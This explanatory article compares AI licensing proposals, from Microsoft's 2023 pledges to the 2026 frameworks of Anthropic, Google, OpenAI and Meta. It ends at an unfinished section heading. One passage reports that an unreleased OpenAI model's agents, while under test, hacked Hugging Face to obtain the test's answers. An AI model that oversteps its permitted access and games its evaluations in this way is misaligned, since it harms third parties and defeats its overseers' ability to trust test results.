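# Company pledges to help governments license advanced AI: sharing knowledge, setting thresholds and enforcing the rules

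## What an AI licence is, and what Microsoft promised in 2023

An AI licence is permission that a developer must obtain from a public authority before training or releasing an artificial intelligence (AI) model. The authority can refuse or withdraw it. A licensing regime consists of a threshold above which the rules apply, requirements for applicants, an authority that decides on applications, and penalties for acting without a licence. Licensing became a serious proposal in American politics in May 2023, when the head of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, suggested it to the Senate. Microsoft, OpenAI's partner and supplier of computing power, endorsed the suggestion nine days later and promised to help governments carry it out.

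Offers of this kind matter because the companies that would need licences also hold much of the knowledge a licensing authority would need, such as what their newest models can do, how to test them and how much computing power was used to train them. An authority may write poor rules without their help, but if it relies on that help it risks regulatory capture, where a regulator serves the firms it regulates instead of the public. By late 2026 Congress had not passed a federal licensing law, so Microsoft had never had to act on its promises under a working licensing regime in the United States.

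### How a licence differs from lighter rules

The tools differ in what happens if a developer files its papers and the authority doesn't reply. A developer that needs a licence must wait until the authority agrees. Under registration, notification, audit or certification, it can normally go ahead.

Microsoft proposed several of these lighter tools in 2023, alongside licensing. One was registration, which puts a model or a company on an official list. In *Voluntary Commitments by Microsoft to Advance Responsible AI Innovation*, a list of fourteen promises from July of that year, Microsoft (2023) backed a national registry of high-risk AI systems on a public website, and pointed to Amsterdam's register of the algorithms the city uses. Another was notification, which requires a developer to tell the authority about an event, such as the start of a large training run. Microsoft wanted this to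 be one of the duties in a licensing regime.

Certification is a statement, by the developer or an approved body, that a product or company meets stated standards. Microsoft suggested that suppliers of important AI systems to the US government should attest that they follow the AI Risk Management Framework, a guide from the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A supplier that refused could lose a government contract but could still sell to everyone else. An audit is an outside assessor's check on a company's conduct or claims. Some auditors visit the laboratory, while an embedded evaluator works inside it with nearly the same access as an employee. Either way, the findings may embarrass the company or help someone sue it, but they stop a release only if another rule gives them that effect.

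The line between licences and other rules is less sharp than the definitions suggest. A duty to notify an authority, followed by a waiting period in which it may object, works much like a licence. So does a certificate, if the law forbids release without one and the state controls who may issue it. Whether a public body can block a release is therefore a better guide than the label on a bill.

Pre-release evaluation is the testing of a model for dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards before the public can use it. It too can be a condition of a licence or happen without one. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), part of the British government, both test frontier models. They do so by agreement with developers, so their testing does not amount to licensing.

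Proposals also differ on when a developer needs permission. According to City A.M.'s *Microsoft rallies behind licensing regime for AI firms to ensure safety*, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a British technology conference in June 2023 that he expected a powerful model would have to pass "some kind of safety review" before deployment, as an aeroplane, a bus or a car does. He thought it should probably get a licence too. Microsoft's written proposals went further and would also require developers to get permission before training such a model.

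Few people want to license every AI model, so each proposal needs a threshold. A compute threshold is based on the amount of calculation used in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. A capability threshold depends on what a model can do, such as giving real help with a biological weapon. A developer-size threshold depends on a company's revenue or research spending. Proposals usually target frontier models, the few most capable general-purpose models at a given time. In 2023 Microsoft used the term "highly capable" models to mean much the same thing. It was willing to start with a compute threshold and wanted to move to one based on capabilities.

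### Altman's testimony and Microsoft's endorsement

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified on 16 May 2023 before the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. Fortune (2023) reported that he and other technology chiefs had visited the White House earlier that month, and that Congress showed no immediate sign of writing sweeping AI rules like those European lawmakers were drafting. Federal agencies had promised to pursue harmful AI products under existing civil rights and consumer laws. Senator Richard Blumenthal opened the hearing by playing a speech that ChatGPT had written, spoken in a clone of his own voice.

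According to *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023), Altman then told the senators that the US government "might consider a combination of licensing and testing requirements" for developing and releasing models above a threshold of capabilities. He added that OpenAI had spent more than six months evaluating GPT-4, its latest model, before releasing it, an evaluation the company chose to do.

Altman's written testimony was softer. It suggested a "combination of licensing or registration requirements", together with incentives for companies to meet safety requirements (SiliconANGLE, 2023). The "or" matters because a registration rule would let OpenAI release a model without anyone's consent. But under questioning from Senator John Kennedy at the same hearing, Altman clearly supported licensing. He said he would first create a new agency that licensed any effort above a certain scale of capabilities and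 could take the licence away.

The law firm Pillsbury named Senators Richard Durbin, Lindsey Graham, Peter Welch and Cory Booker among those who supported a new federal AI agency. A note from another law firm, Akin Gump's *Senate Judiciary OpenAI Hearing* (2023), reports that Altman also voiced support for a national regulator. But according to Hendrix, IBM's witness, Christina Montgomery, urged Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself. Companies would assess the impact of high-risk uses and attest that they had done so, which is certification in the terms used above.

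On 25 May came Microsoft's *Governing AI* (2023), with the subtitle *A Blueprint for the Future* ("the Blueprint" for short). Microsoft endorsed Altman's call in it and supported "the establishment of a new regulator" to run the regime. The company was hardly a bystander. It had built a supercomputer in Iowa for OpenAI's exclusive use, with more than 10,000 of the specialised chips that train large models, and GPT-4 ran on Azure, its cloud service. (A national regime would also raise the question of preemption, the displacement of state laws by a federal law, which became more pressing once states began to write AI bills of their own.)

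The Blueprint divides AI into layers and gives each its own rules. Microsoft thought existing law would be enough in many areas for applications, the products people use. For example, laws against discrimination in lending still apply when a bank uses AI. Microsoft wanted new law for the most capable models and for the datacentres that train and run them, and it proposed licences for both. The main reason it gave was that developers had sometimes learned the outer limits of what these models could do only after a controlled release to users, despite rigorous testing.

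### The wording of the three pledges

The promises themselves sit in a box under the heading "Microsoft commitments to an AI licensing regime". There are three:

1. On the threshold, Microsoft "will share our specialized knowledge about advanced AI models" in order to "help governments define the regulatory threshold".
2. On the requirements, Microsoft "will support governments in their efforts to define the requirements" that an applicant must meet "to obtain a license to develop or deploy a highly capable foundation model".
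3. On enforcement, Microsoft "will support government efforts to ensure the effective enforcement of a licensing regime".

Taken at face value, the first pledge would oblige Microsoft to tell officials things they could not easily learn elsewhere, such as how abilities change as training runs grow, or which tests reveal a dangerous ability. That could mean handing over unpublished test results or sending an engineer to a meeting. The longer text of the Blueprint does not specify which. It also weakens the promise a little, because it says that "we and other leading AI developers will need to share" this knowledge, which makes sharing a need for the whole industry rather than the Microsoft undertaking presented in the box.

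Under the second pledge, Microsoft would help write licensing requirements that it expects to have to meet itself. The Blueprint gives more detail here. Microsoft envisaged that applicants would give advance notice of large training runs and assess the risks comprehensively, looking for dangerous or breakthrough capabilities. Experts from inside and outside the company would test the model extensively before release, with several checkpoints, and monitoring would continue afterwards. Microsoft also set three goals for the regime: ensuring safety, keeping information flowing between licence holders and their regulator, and giving countries with shared aims a basis for cooperation. Cooperation matters because anyone who holds a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) can easily move them across a border.

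Nearly all of these requirements are procedures. Microsoft proposed that controls on deployment should depend on the level of risk and on how well users and regulators could manage the remaining risk, but it did not propose a level of risk at which the regulator should refuse a licence. An applicant could run every required test and report bad results, and the regulator would still have no standard in the Blueprint for refusing the application.

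In the body of the paper, the third pledge is a policy proposal. Microsoft would support enforcement "by also imposing licensing requirements on the operators of AI datacenters" that host the testing or deployment of these models. Someone who read only the box would probably take the pledge to mean that Microsoft would cooperate with inspectors, report breaches and accept penalties. To get a licence, an operator would have to satisfy the authorities about its cybersecurity, physical security and safety architecture, and possibly about its compliance with export controls. In some cases it would also carry out know-your-customer checks, a duty borrowed from banking, to verify who is using a service and report suspicious use. Microsoft also raised the possibility that operators should report to a regulator any use of computing power large enough to look like a major training run.

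Microsoft is a very large datacentre operator, so the proposal would put it under a second licence, which is a real burden to volunteer for. The proposal would also require anyone who builds a highly capable model to rent from a licensed operator or become one, and Microsoft rents out datacentre capacity. Microsoft answered in the Blueprint that developers would have several vendors to choose from and could run their own cloud if it met the standards. Licensing datacentres is different from helping to enforce the rules against Microsoft as a developer, and the pledge contains nothing specific about such help.

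All three licensing pledges are vaguer than other promises Microsoft made in the same months. In the Blueprint, the company promised to work over the summer on implementing NIST's framework across its AI services and to publish a transparency report every year. In July, Microsoft joined Alphabet, Anthropic and OpenAI in promising the White House an update on evaluation standards at the end of 2023. An outsider can check whether Microsoft kept each of these promises. In the licensing pledges, Microsoft promised to "share" and "support", but it set no date, did not define how much help would count, and named no recipient more specific than "governments".

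This makes the promises hard to break, and makes it hard to show that they have been kept. Openly lobbying against a licensing bill of the kind the Blueprint describes would be a fairly clear breach. Silence about such a bill would be arguable, as would support for one with a much weaker mechanism. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, can act against companies whose public statements deceive consumers, but a promise to "support" something would give it little basis for a case.

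### The July and October restatements

On 21 July 2023 the White House announced a set of voluntary commitments on AI. The signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023). On the same day, Microsoft published its own list of fourteen commitments, which is easy to confuse with the White House set.

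The common text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), contains eight commitments. The companies agreed to have experts attack their models in search of flaws (red-teaming), to share information about risks with one another and with governments, to protect unreleased model weights, to reward outsiders who report weaknesses, to help users recognise AI-generated sound and images, to publish reports on what their models can and cannot do, to study risks to society, and to build systems that address problems such as cancer and climate change. None of the eight mentions a licence. The closest is the second, which includes sharing information about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulation covered substantially the same issues, and each company could promise more.

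Microsoft's *Our commitments to advance safe, secure, and trustworthy AI* (2023) endorses all the commitments that companies jointly made to the White House and describes Microsoft as "independently committing to several others". Licensing is one of those others, so the White House commitments do not include an industry promise to accept it.

The list of fourteen reduces the three pledges of May to one. Under item 8, Microsoft "will support the development of a licensing regime" for the secure development and deployment of highly capable models. Under item 9, it promises similar support for know-your-customer checks on AI services, which in May had been part of the discussion of datacentres. The detail under item 8 repeats much of the Blueprint, including the new regulator, the testing requirements and the datacentre licences, but omits the offer of specialised knowledge. "The administrator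 of the licensing regime" is now to define the threshold, and Microsoft gives its opinion on where it should lie. Under cybersecurity, Microsoft keeps a narrower form of the second pledge, promising to help define security standards, including any that a future licensing regime might need.

The third statement came in October, before Britain hosted the first global summit on AI safety. The British government had asked leading companies to describe their policies in nine areas, as the UK Government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) explains, and it published the answers on 27 October. The day before, according to the UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had announced the AI Safety Institute, which later became UK AISI.

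In its answer, Microsoft supported "a globally coordinated licensing regime" for highly capable frontier models. Smith had already argued in London in June that licensing was necessary nationally and internationally, as City A.M.'s *‘Get the companies under control!’* reported. Microsoft wrote that such a regime would chiefly provide a regular review of good practice and reliable channels between licence holders and regulators. The passage on licensing does not mention any knowledge Microsoft had passed to a government since May, or any draft rule it had helped to write.

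The same section of the answer describes something close to a private licence. Since 2021, a joint Deployment Safety Board of Microsoft and OpenAI had reviewed frontier models, including GPT-4, before their first release or later deployment, once they crossed a capability threshold that the two companies had defined together. The companies therefore already had a threshold, an application file and a deciding body, which suggests that Microsoft had relevant experience to share. Under a public regime, however, someone with no stake in the product would make the decision.

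Microsoft's wording was looser still in a later British edition of the Blueprint, *Governing AI: A blueprint for the UK*. In May 2023 the company had written that the most capable models would require "new regulations and licensing", best implemented by a new government agency. In the matching passage of the British edition, it called only for "new regulations" and did not mention an agency. It also welcomed the British government's plan to rely on existing regulators for applications of AI. However, the diagram beside the passage still shows licences for training and deployment, so Microsoft may have changed the wording more to shorten it and suit a different audience than because it had changed its mind about licensing.

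## The case for government approval with developers' help

Microsoft's main reason for wanting licences in 2023 was that testing had sometimes failed to show what a model could do. The full argument for having a public authority approve frontier models in advance is longer and rests on four claims:

1. Some of the harm that a frontier model could do would be irreversible.
2. Competition punishes a developer that waits while its rivals carry on.
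3. Voluntary promises bind only the developers careful enough to make them and keep them.
4. Most of the knowledge that rule-writers need sits inside a few companies.

The first three claims support approval by a public authority. The fourth supports giving developers a role in designing the system, which someone could reject while still accepting the case for approval.

### Irreversible harm

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) set out the argument in academic form two months after Altman's testimony. Its 24 authors included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, so the paper is an example of developers' staff helping to shape the rules. The authors and their employers did not necessarily agree with everything in it.

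The paper starts from three problems. Dangerous abilities can appear without warning, because skills sometimes improve suddenly as models grow and because users keep finding new ones after release. Safeguards are unreliable, because users find ways around a model's training to refuse harmful requests. The third problem is that models spread. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them, and within a week people had posted them on several websites. A fine might have deterred the next leak, but it could not have undone this one. Ordinary enforcement penalises a company only after it breaks a rule, which is why Anderljung and colleagues also considered licences.

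Unpredictable abilities are also a problem for licensing. The paper quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, as saying that a company must deploy a model to a million people before it discovers some of what the model can do. An official examiner would presumably miss those abilities as well. Anderljung and colleagues propose continued checks after release, with a light reassessment every three months or so, another before each large update, and the means to withdraw a model at short notice. But a developer can withdraw a model only while it controls the weights, so the case for prior approval is strongest for models whose weights the developer plans to publish. Theft of the weights is another worry, and it can happen before release.

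A licence required only for release would not have prevented a serious incident in July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well an unreleased model could exploit software flaws when the model's agents (copies that act on their own) worked together to hack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, where they expected to find some of the test's answers. This account comes from *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, an article in The American Conservative that is hostile to Amodei's proposals.

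In September, Amodei cited the incident as one of two reasons his position had hardened, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. The other was that AI systems had begun to help build their successors. He warned that within six to twelve months, more capable agents could create lasting networks of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This forecast comes from the head of a company with a stake in the rules. The July attack is firmer evidence, and because it happened during a test, it is a reason to control training and internal use as well as release.

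### Why a careful company might not wait

A developer that spends three extra months on tests can lose customers to its rivals in that time. A rule that applies to every developer removes most of that disadvantage, at least within one country. In the September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei called regulation of all American frontier companies the most effective way to slow down, because it would reach those "unwilling to cooperate voluntarily". Companies could also agree on limits among themselves, but he thought some useful kinds of coordination were legally difficult and would need government support. Competition law is an obvious obstacle, since an agreement between rivals to hold back products can look like a cartel.

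Anthropic's own conduct gives this claim some support. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, discusses complaints by Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company. One concerns the third version of the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's voluntary safety policy, which dropped the company's commitment to slow or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance about the risks. If competition can weaken such a promise at a company that presents itself as unusually careful, it will probably do the same elsewhere.

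There is some evidence that a company can wait alone despite competition. On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Anthropic had just listed its shares on the Nasdaq, and they rose 5% that day, according to *Anthropic* (2026), a report in the Greek business newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος. One day's trading is weak evidence, but competition seems to limit how long a company will wait alone rather than prevent it from waiting at all. That limit is enough for the argument for approval, provided that making a model safe can take longer than a company's lead over its rivals allows.

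Amodei compared AI with aviation and medicines to argue that voluntary promises are not enough, according to the Turkish broadcaster NTV's report *Yapay zekada "kontrol kaybı" kaygısı. Anthropic'ten beş maddelik yasa önerisi* (2026). He wrote that even if most companies operate safely, one that doesn't is enough to endanger the public. Anderljung and colleagues likewise thought that voluntary certification could prepare the way for regulation but would probably be insufficient on its own.

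Companies can also weaken their own promises. Anthropic and then OpenAI promised to give embedded evaluators the same access as an employee. According to thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by December the companies were letting evaluators in but withholding part of that access to protect their intellectual property.

### The licence that Anderljung and colleagues described

The 2023 paper describes two possible licences. A developer would need a deployment licence to release a new frontier model widely, and would get it by showing that it met a set of safety standards, much as a drug company must test a medicine before selling it. A development licence would come earlier, and might require strong security against theft and a risk assessment before each new training run. Requiring permission at the development stage is rarer, but the paper cites precedents. In the United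 States, experimental aircraft need a special certificate before anyone may test them, and laboratories that handle certain dangerous germs and toxins must register and accept inspections.

They also gave the regulator a ground for refusal, which Microsoft's Blueprint lacked. They sorted models into four levels of assessed risk:

- A model with no severe risk needs no special restrictions.
- A model whose risks remain uncertain needs careful monitoring, perhaps for a year.
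- A model with some severe risks but also safe uses needs strong safeguards, such as know-your-customer checks.
- A model with severe risks that nobody can reduce with enough confidence should stay unreleased, and the developer should consider deleting it.

The hard part is measuring which level a model belongs to, and the authors admitted that the tests were at an early stage.

They considered licensing justified only for the riskiest activities, where there was evidence of possible large-scale harm and other approaches looked inadequate. They warned that licensing the models of 2023 could burden developers out of proportion to the danger, and they wanted governments to invest in safety standards, evaluation methods and expert staff before introducing licensing. Anyone who cites the paper in support of a licensing law today therefore has to show that its conditions are now met.

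### Anthropic's proposals of 2026

In June 2026, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take or how best to test for them, so an early law might have created pointless work while missing the real dangers. Anthropic had therefore supported transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois, which make developers disclose their safety procedures and tests. He now thought transparency was not enough. His main evidence was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose hacking abilities he considered a danger to banks, infrastructure and national security.

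Amodei wanted to copy the Federal Aviation Administration. He argued that frontier models, like aeroplanes, should have to pass technical tests, and that the government should block or reverse the release of a model that fails them. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Either a government agency or private organisations under government inspection could run them. He limited the power to block releases to those four risks and wanted protection against political favouritism. He added that stricter measures might become necessary if models came to resemble nuclear materials more than aeroplanes. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), he also argued that President Trump's executive order on AI should go further and make testing compulsory.

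Anthropic (2026) published the detailed version alongside the essay as its *Advanced AI Framework*. The framework would apply to developers above set levels of training compute and company size. Each developer would publish a safety framework, follow it, and certify every year that it had done so. It would test its models for the four risks and publish the results with each significant new release. It would also publish a report on its overall risks every six months. Within six months of the law's enactment, each developer would have to start engaging an independent evaluator. The evaluator would see the unredacted reports, work with the developer's most capable models, question the company, and publish a review stating any disagreement.

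A government agency would then look for any of four violations:

- The developer has not completed or published the required documents or evaluation.
- The evaluator lacked qualifications or independence.
- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The developer's assessment or the evaluator's found that the models, as deployed, pose a significant risk of catastrophe despite their safeguards.

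The agency could seek fines, a ban on deploying further covered models until the developer fixed the problem, or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use.

Anthropic was less certain about how much power to give the agency and offered lawmakers a choice of restraints. One was to make the agency sue, with emergency measures that would lapse unless a court upheld them. Another, "cabined discretion", would let the agency act only on listed violations, not on its own view of the risk. This would protect developers from a hostile or partisan official, but the agency would be unable to act if a lenient evaluator passed a dangerous model and the paperwork was in order. In its letter of 15 October to Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, Anthropic chose the first approach, under which the agency would need a court order to block a model.

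A draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress leaked that autumn and drew criticism. Calvin read it as displacing significant parts of state law and making it extremely hard for the federal government to block a model. That is hard to reconcile with the June framework, in which Anthropic opposed preempting state law unless federal rules at least matched the strongest measures it was proposing.

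Amodei went further on 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) lists five proposals: risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally, independent testing backed by a power to block, embedded evaluators, a waiting period, and safety thresholds a company must meet before advancing its models. Government agencies or organisations they license would do the testing. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), an opinion piece otherwise scathing about him, reports that the power to block would now cover internal training and use as well as release, under a defined administrative process.

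The waiting period is the newest element. For 60 to 90 days after training a frontier model, a company could not use that model to improve later models' abilities, with narrow exceptions for safety work. Regulators could extend the period. Amodei compared it to a control rod, which slows a nuclear reaction, and said he hoped it would keep people involved in development and give them time for more tests. Anthropic said it would try a 14-day version on itself.

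Some critics think the danger Amodei describes calls for more than this. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, responded by promoting a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. If the worst harms are irreversible, a regulator that approves one dangerous model by mistake may not get a second chance. Amodei had already rejected a halt as neither feasible nor desirable in the essay, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are large, and he believes companies can build it safely. The last reason matters most here, because if he is wrong about it, even a well-run licensing system would approve models that nobody knows how to make safe.

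### How close this comes to a licence

Under the June framework, a developer would not need the agency's consent to release a model, and only evaluators might need a licence. The fourth violation concerns models "as deployed", and the ban applies to further models, so a dangerous model could reach the public before the agency acted. In air travel, which Anderljung and colleagues give as an example of licensing, regulators must give permission first. Anthropic's framework is therefore weaker than Amodei's comparison with aviation suggests, and it fits awkwardly with his argument about irreversible harm.

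The November proposals come closer to licensing. An authority that can stop a training run has one of the main powers of a licensing body, even if the developer can start the run without permission. The safety thresholds would amount to a licence if an official had to confirm that a company had met them, but to certification backed by a government veto if the company could confirm this itself. The waiting period falls short of a licence because the developer can go ahead without approval when it ends, unless the regulator extends it.

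As thezvi points out, the major laboratories already test their models before release, so a legal duty to test changes little unless somebody can act on a bad result. The details of the power to block a release therefore matter more than the list of tests.

Microsoft's Brad Smith was less specific in October 2026, when he called for enforceable rules. Such rules need not involve licences. They could instead require developers to publish test results and fine those that don't. On licensing, Microsoft's 2023 promises therefore remain firmer than Smith's call. Common Dreams judged Amodei's November proposals more detailed than those from Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and xAI, and more explicit about limits.

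### Whether developers have to volunteer what they know

The claim about knowledge is the weakest of the four. Developers know things about their models that officials don't, but that doesn't mean governments must rely on their goodwill to find out. Anderljung and colleagues list several ways for a regulator to get information. It can invite companies to disclose it, require them to, audit them, or protect employees who report problems. Only the first depends on a company's willingness to help. Governments have long required disclosure in other areas. American law, for example, has required companies to publish regular financial reports since 1934.

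Compulsory disclosure has also begun in AI. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and Anthropic acknowledged that it requires the kind of transparency several laboratories had practised voluntarily. Anthropic's June framework would require much more. Developers would have to report serious safety incidents within 15 days, provide details of their security on request, and answer evaluators' reasonable questions. Employees could raise concerns anonymously, and the law would forbid intentionally misleading statements about safety. With these powers, a government could obtain most of the information Microsoft offered to share in 2023 without relying on the company to volunteer it.

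Practical judgement is harder to compel. Amodei says that Anthropic has repeatedly seen this problem with its own safety policy: requirements that matter very little can end up taking 95% of the compliance effort, while some of the biggest risks are missing from the list. Officials who have never run such a policy would struggle to guess which requirements are worth having. Anderljung and colleagues describe drawing out a new model's abilities as often something of an "art". A law can make a company hand over the results of its tests, but it can't easily make the company suggest a better test. (Amodei's example also shows that developers can misjudge the risks themselves, so their advice needs checking.)

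A company may also write a less substantial document under compulsion than it would willingly. Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary statement of best practice. According to thezvi, this shows that a company will file one document for the law and keep another "for real" if it has to. He doubts that the law could specify a risk report in a way that a determined company would find very hard to game. But a company that would game a compulsory report could also be selective in its voluntary help, and officials would have less power to challenge it.

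Governments can develop some of this judgement themselves. Anderljung and colleagues wanted them to prioritise hiring AI experts, because a regulator that knows much less than the industry is easier to capture. They also suggested using independent experts, rotating staff, and making former regulators wait before they work for companies they regulated. CAISI and UK AISI already employ people who test frontier models, and a law could require developers to give them access.

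Developers' help is therefore most useful early on, while officials are still learning what to ask for and which tests are worth requiring. Microsoft's offer to help define the requirements for a licence could be valuable at that stage. Its offer to share knowledge for setting the threshold is less valuable where a law can oblige developers to report the underlying figures.

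## The case for lighter rules, or none before release

Governments can impose binding rules on frontier developers without having an official decide which models the public gets. Google and OpenAI both published plans along these lines in June 2026, the same month as Anthropic's framework. Meta and the Trump administration want even lighter rules, with no compulsory step before a release.

### Google's private regulator

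In 2023, while Microsoft and OpenAI were asking for a licensing agency, Google recommended a decentralised "hub-and-spoke" system to the federal government, as Reason's *Google Comes Out Against a 'Department of A.I.'* reported with approval. By 2026 Google did want a new body, though a private one. In *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026), it proposed a "frontier AI regulatory organization", or FARO. (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed*, call it the Federal AI Regulation Organization.)

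Google's proposal is based partly on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for its members, American brokerage firms, under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). A FARO would work similarly. The industry would fund it, and its board would consist of independent directors and industry representatives. A federal agency, such as the Commerce Department, would supervise it and have final authority. A company would become a member once it had developed a frontier model. Google would accept 10^26 FLOP of training compute as the first definition of such a model, but it wants a capability threshold to replace this promptly.

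Each member would publish its own safety framework. Before releasing a "materially new" frontier model (one that is "significantly more capable", as Pielemeier and colleagues put it), the company would attest to the FARO that it had followed its framework and applied appropriate standards for testing and reducing risk. Once a year, an outside auditor would use a fixed set of documents to check whether the company had followed its framework. The company could respond to the findings before the report became final, and the report would go to the FARO in confidence.

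A developer with an undemanding framework could pass all of these audits. Google presents them as a first stage, until the FARO adopts standards that auditors could use to judge the models themselves.

How close Google's plan comes to licensing depends on what the FARO could do if it disbelieved a company's attestation, which Google doesn't spell out. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, points out that bodies like FINRA can fine their members and exclude them from the market. Most brokers can barely operate without being members. A FARO with the same power would in effect license companies, though not individual models. The Cato Institute also describes how the SEC took more and more control over the private bodies it supervises. A plan that starts as self-regulation may not stay that way.

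The idea advanced quickly in Washington. According to Lawfare, one of its contributors proposed a FINRA for AI in April 2026, Google adopted the structure in June, and Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, published his own version in July. Fortune (2026) cited a Bloomberg report that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar proposal, with the SEC as supervisor, and that the White House was reviewing it.

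### OpenAI's tester without a veto

By 2025, OpenAI's chief executive had turned against requiring approval before release. The company's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposed government testing instead. It asked Congress to make CAISI a permanent institution with its own funding and access to classified computers. Once CAISI had enough capacity, the law would require the most capable models to undergo a CAISI evaluation before public release. CAISI would test what the model can do and how well its safeguards work, and recommend changes, but its role would be "not to approve or block deployments". The developer would make that decision, publish the findings and explain its response. If CAISI missed a statutory deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

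OpenAI has since been less definite about who could stop a model. In September its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, called for mandatory national rules in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026). He wanted governments to set shared safety thresholds at which development should slow or stop, but he didn't say who would order this. Pielemeier and colleagues, working from other OpenAI statements, found that the company had not addressed whether CAISI should be able to halt a release.

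The June plan has some force even without a veto. Federal agencies could not use a frontier model that had skipped a recognised evaluation, and developers would face penalties for breaking their testing and reporting duties. A developer would also struggle to explain away a published CAISI warning in court after an accident. But it could still publish the warning and release the model. Supporters of licensing reply that a lawsuit comes too late when the harm is irreversible, and they are right about that. Publicity and liability may be enough for harm that a company can repair or pay for.

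*MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique by the Institute for Security and Technology, argues that OpenAI's plan describes the preemption of state laws in far more detail than the measurement methods, thresholds and assessors it depends on. If Congress enacted preemption first, states could lose their rules before the federal replacement worked.

### Ball's objection to a single licensing body

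Dean Ball helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 and then joined the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. In *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, written in April 2026 after Anthropic had announced Mythos, he rejected government control of the laboratories, a purely hands-off approach, and a licensing regime like that of the Food and Drug Administration. He could hardly imagine one licensing body dealing with all the varied risks of a general-purpose technology. He also argued that the body would hold too much power over such a basic technology and would face political pressure from both the AI industry and its opponents.

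Supporters of licensing have what seems a good answer to the first point, which is to narrow the licensing authority's job. If the authority may refuse a model only because of the four risks in Anthropic's framework, it doesn't need a view on tutoring software or hiring tools. Those four risks still call for very different experts, but a government that already employs specialists in computer security and biological weapons can lend them to the authority.

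The second point is harder to answer, because even a narrow power to block models is a power over some of the most valuable products in the economy. A hostile official could use a cyber risk as a pretext to block a model from a company that had annoyed the president. Anthropic suggests that the agency should have to persuade a court, which would reduce this danger but also slow the agency in an emergency.

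Ball would start with a national version of the transparency laws in California and New York, and money for CAISI and other agencies to test models for national security risks. He would then create a network of private organisations to inspect the largest developers and check their claims about safeguards. He named METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), Apollo Research and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute as early examples. Competing inspectors would spread the power that a licensing body concentrates, and could expose false claims that officials had missed.

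However, an inspector of this kind checks only whether the company told the truth, so a company that truthfully reported a dangerous model with weak safeguards would pass. In Ball's scheme, the company would still decide whether to release the model, under whatever pressure its customers, insurers and the government could apply.

### Meta's offer of early access

In August 2026, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, took a position further from licensing. In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, he proposed that leading laboratories lend the government technical staff and give it "intermediate training checkpoints", which are copies of a model saved partway through training. Officials and engineers could then use the model to find and fix weaknesses in critical systems before anyone else had access to it. He opposed a rigid review timeline for every model and wrote that slowing American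 releases "even by a month" could add significant risk to American leadership.

Meta's offer resembles Microsoft's 2023 promise to share specialised knowledge, but it is more specific about what the government would get. Microsoft's promise was meant to help governments decide who needs a licence, while Meta is offering models and staff so that the government has less reason to hold up a release.

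Early access would help most with software flaws, which defenders can patch if they have time. It would help less with a biological threat, because nobody can fix the human body's vulnerabilities in a few weeks. A partly trained model is also an imperfect guide to the finished one. Its abilities will grow, and developers usually leave much of the training to refuse harmful requests until near the end, so the government might learn little about whether the safeguards work.

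Zuckerberg's wider argument is about power. He told Axios that centralisation worried him more than any of the specific risks others were discussing. In the essay, he argued that if only one person had a superhuman hacking system, that person could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, people would use it to secure their own systems. This is plausible for cyber defence, at least after a period of repair. But the argument assumes that defence can keep up with attack, and Meta offers much less evidence of that for biology. Zuckerberg called for humility there and said the strategy should change if harmful examples emerged, which would be too late if the first example were an irreversible catastrophe.

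Meta's independent board of directors would approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether each model met them. This would be a check on the chief executive, but Frazier (2026) recalls in *Manifesto Destiny*, a largely sympathetic piece for the Cato Institute, that Meta's earlier experiments in sharing power disappointed. Facebook let users vote on some policies but later dropped the votes, and its Oversight Board for content decisions has largely fallen short of expectations.

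### The White House accord

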